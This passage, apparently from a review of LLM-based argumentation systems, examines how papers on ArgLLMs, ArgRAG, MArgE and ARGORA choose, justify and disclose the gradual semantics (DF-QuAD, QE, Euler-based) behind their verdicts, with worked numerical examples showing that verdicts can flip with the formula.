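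The approach has also been used for forecasting. Jin and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Gorur, Rago and Toni that combines QBAFs from several agents to predict events. Combining them will probably put several arguments on the same side, and it then starts to matter whether the semantics adds their strengths or multiplies the amounts by which they fall short of full strength.

### How good the reasons are

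Freedman and colleagues come closest to a formal argument for DF-QuAD, presenting their contestability theorem as showing that DF-QuAD is suitable for ArgLLMs. But QE provides the same guarantee and, with some exceptions, a stronger one, so a reader who cares most about contestability would probably choose QE.

In MArgE, Ng and colleagues argue more broadly that a formal semantics, "e.g., DF-QuAD", makes the verdict faithful to the argument tree and logically consistent with the theory of computational argumentation. This supports using a formula rather than a language model's free judgement, but it doesn't favour DF-QuAD over QE, which has the same grounding in theory and may return the opposite verdict. One of the two works they cite for the theory is by Amgoud and Ben-Naim, who proposed the Euler-based semantics and several principles that DF-QuAD violates.

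Accuracy could be a better reason, since a system for checking claims ought to get them right. MArgE's results favour DF-QuAD over QE, but that comparison is in an appendix, and the description of the main method introduces DF-QuAD only as an example of a suitable semantics. ArgLLM's results don't favour DF-QuAD overall, and ArgRAG's results differ little between formulas. A developer could justify a formula by accuracy if it was the most accurate on validation data that resembled the intended use, and again on fresh data. None of the four papers reports choosing its formula this way.

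Precedent probably influenced the choice of semantics more than the papers state. MArgE, a variant of ArgLLMs, keeps the DF-QuAD formula, and ARGORA, which cites ArgLLMs as related work, also starts from DF-QuAD. Reusing a formula helps researchers compare a new system's results with the old one's, because fewer parts have changed, but that comparability doesn't benefit someone whose claim the system rejects.

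Jin and colleagues filter out near-duplicate arguments in ARGORA partly because these cause saturation. Saturation is especially severe under DF-QuAD, ARGORA's default, so they also had reason to consider changing the semantics as another way to reduce it.

### Naming, justifying and showing dependence

A paper can disclose three things about its formula: its name, so that others can repeat the calculation; a reason to prefer it; and whether a particular verdict would change under a different formula. The four papers do well at naming their formulas and poorly at justifying them, and they do hardly anything to show whether their verdicts depend on the choice of formula.

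Naming the semantics lets readers catch mistakes by repeating the calculation, which they could not do with a language model's account of its own reasoning. Using the printed equations, readers can reproduce the strengths in ArgRAG's coffee example to within 0.01, but only if passage 3's sole link to another passage is its contradiction with passage 1. The paper's sample explanation, however, gives passage 2 as the reason for rejecting passage 3, which the calculation shows is the wrong passage.

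Reproducing a verdict sometimes requires more than the name of the formula. For a graph with loops, it also requires the numerical method, its step size and when it stops, all of which Zhu and colleagues specify. The rule for ties matters too. ArgRAG labels a claim that scores exactly 0.5 True and an ArgLLM labels it False, but Ng and colleagues describe the ArgLLM rule as if a tie meant True.

ARGORA produces a technical report after each decision, which Jin and colleagues describe as a verifiable record of the base scores, argument graphs, final strengths, effects of removing arguments, and any override of the result. Their summary doesn't list the formula, but the report may still include it, since the formula is a setting and not a computed quantity. If it doesn't, a technically minded reader could usually work out the formula from the numbers. For example, an argument with a base score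 of 0.5 and one supporter at 0.6 finishes at 0.80 under DF-QuAD, 0.69 under SD-DF-QuAD, 0.63 under QE and 0.61 under the two Euler formulas. The reader would need an argument with several supporters or attackers to tell the two Euler formulas apart.

A complete record is not enough to show whether a decision depends on the choice of semantics. ARGORA can search for any single link whose removal would change the winning answer, and Jin and colleagues suggest that finding none is evidence of a robust decision. But the search keeps the formula fixed, so it does not test whether a different formula would change the winner. Suppose one answer starts at 0.5 and has three supporters at 0.6, while a rival starts at 0.9 and has no arguments. Under DF-QuAD, the first answer wins by 0.97 to 0.90. It still wins, with 0.92, after any one supporter is removed, so the search would find no such link and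 the decision would appear robust. Under QE, the first answer reaches only 0.88 and the rival wins.

Explanations in plain language can completely hide the formula's role. For an accepted claim, ArgRAG can generate a sentence that names the strongest supporter as the reason for acceptance and the strongest attacker as the point against it. In the earlier example with three separate supporters and two attackers that reinforce each other, the user would read that ArgRAG accepted the claim because of a passage with a strength of 0.50, despite one with a strength of 0.65. That makes sense only to someone who knows that QE adds up the strengths of all the passages on each side.

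One more line would fix this: "True under QE (0.52) and the Euler-based semantics (0.55), False under DF-QuAD (0.44)." The system already has the graph and the scores, so adding the line requires only a few extra calculations and no further calls to a language model. Of the systems discussed here, the web application for ArgLLMs comes closest to this because its users can switch formulas and compare the results, but they have to know that the setting matters and think to change it.

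### What to make of the silence

The researchers have good reasons for saying little about their choice of semantics. Their systems are research prototypes, and they write for specialists who know that several semantics exist. Freedman and colleagues and Jin and colleagues link to their code, and Zhu and colleagues name the software library that computes their argument strengths, so a reader can swap the formula and rerun the system. Conference papers also have limited space, and a team whose main contribution is a new way to generate arguments may reasonably give little of it to a component borrowed from earlier work.

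Nothing in the papers suggests that the researchers hid anything. Freedman and colleagues published a theorem in which a rival formula does better than their own, and Jin and colleagues reported the results of whichever formula beat their default. Researchers who didn't explain their choice may simply have thought it was minor, and the small differences in accuracy gave them some reason to think so.

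The defence is weaker when such a system makes decisions about people. The titles of the ArgLLM, ArgRAG and MArgE papers describe their methods as explainable, contestable or justifiable, but a patient or loan applicant can't be expected to download the code and test another semantics. Whoever deploys the system would have to justify the choice of semantics, and would find little in the papers to draw on.

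These papers are also few, hand-picked and not independent of one another. Freedman, Rago and Toni worked on both ArgLLMs and MArgE, Toni also worked on ArgEval, and Rago and Toni worked on the forecasting system. DF-QuAD may therefore appear often because of the habits of one research group at Imperial College London, more than because of a consensus in the field. This sample is not enough to determine how often developers elsewhere justify their formula, or what companies tell users of systems they have never described in a paper.
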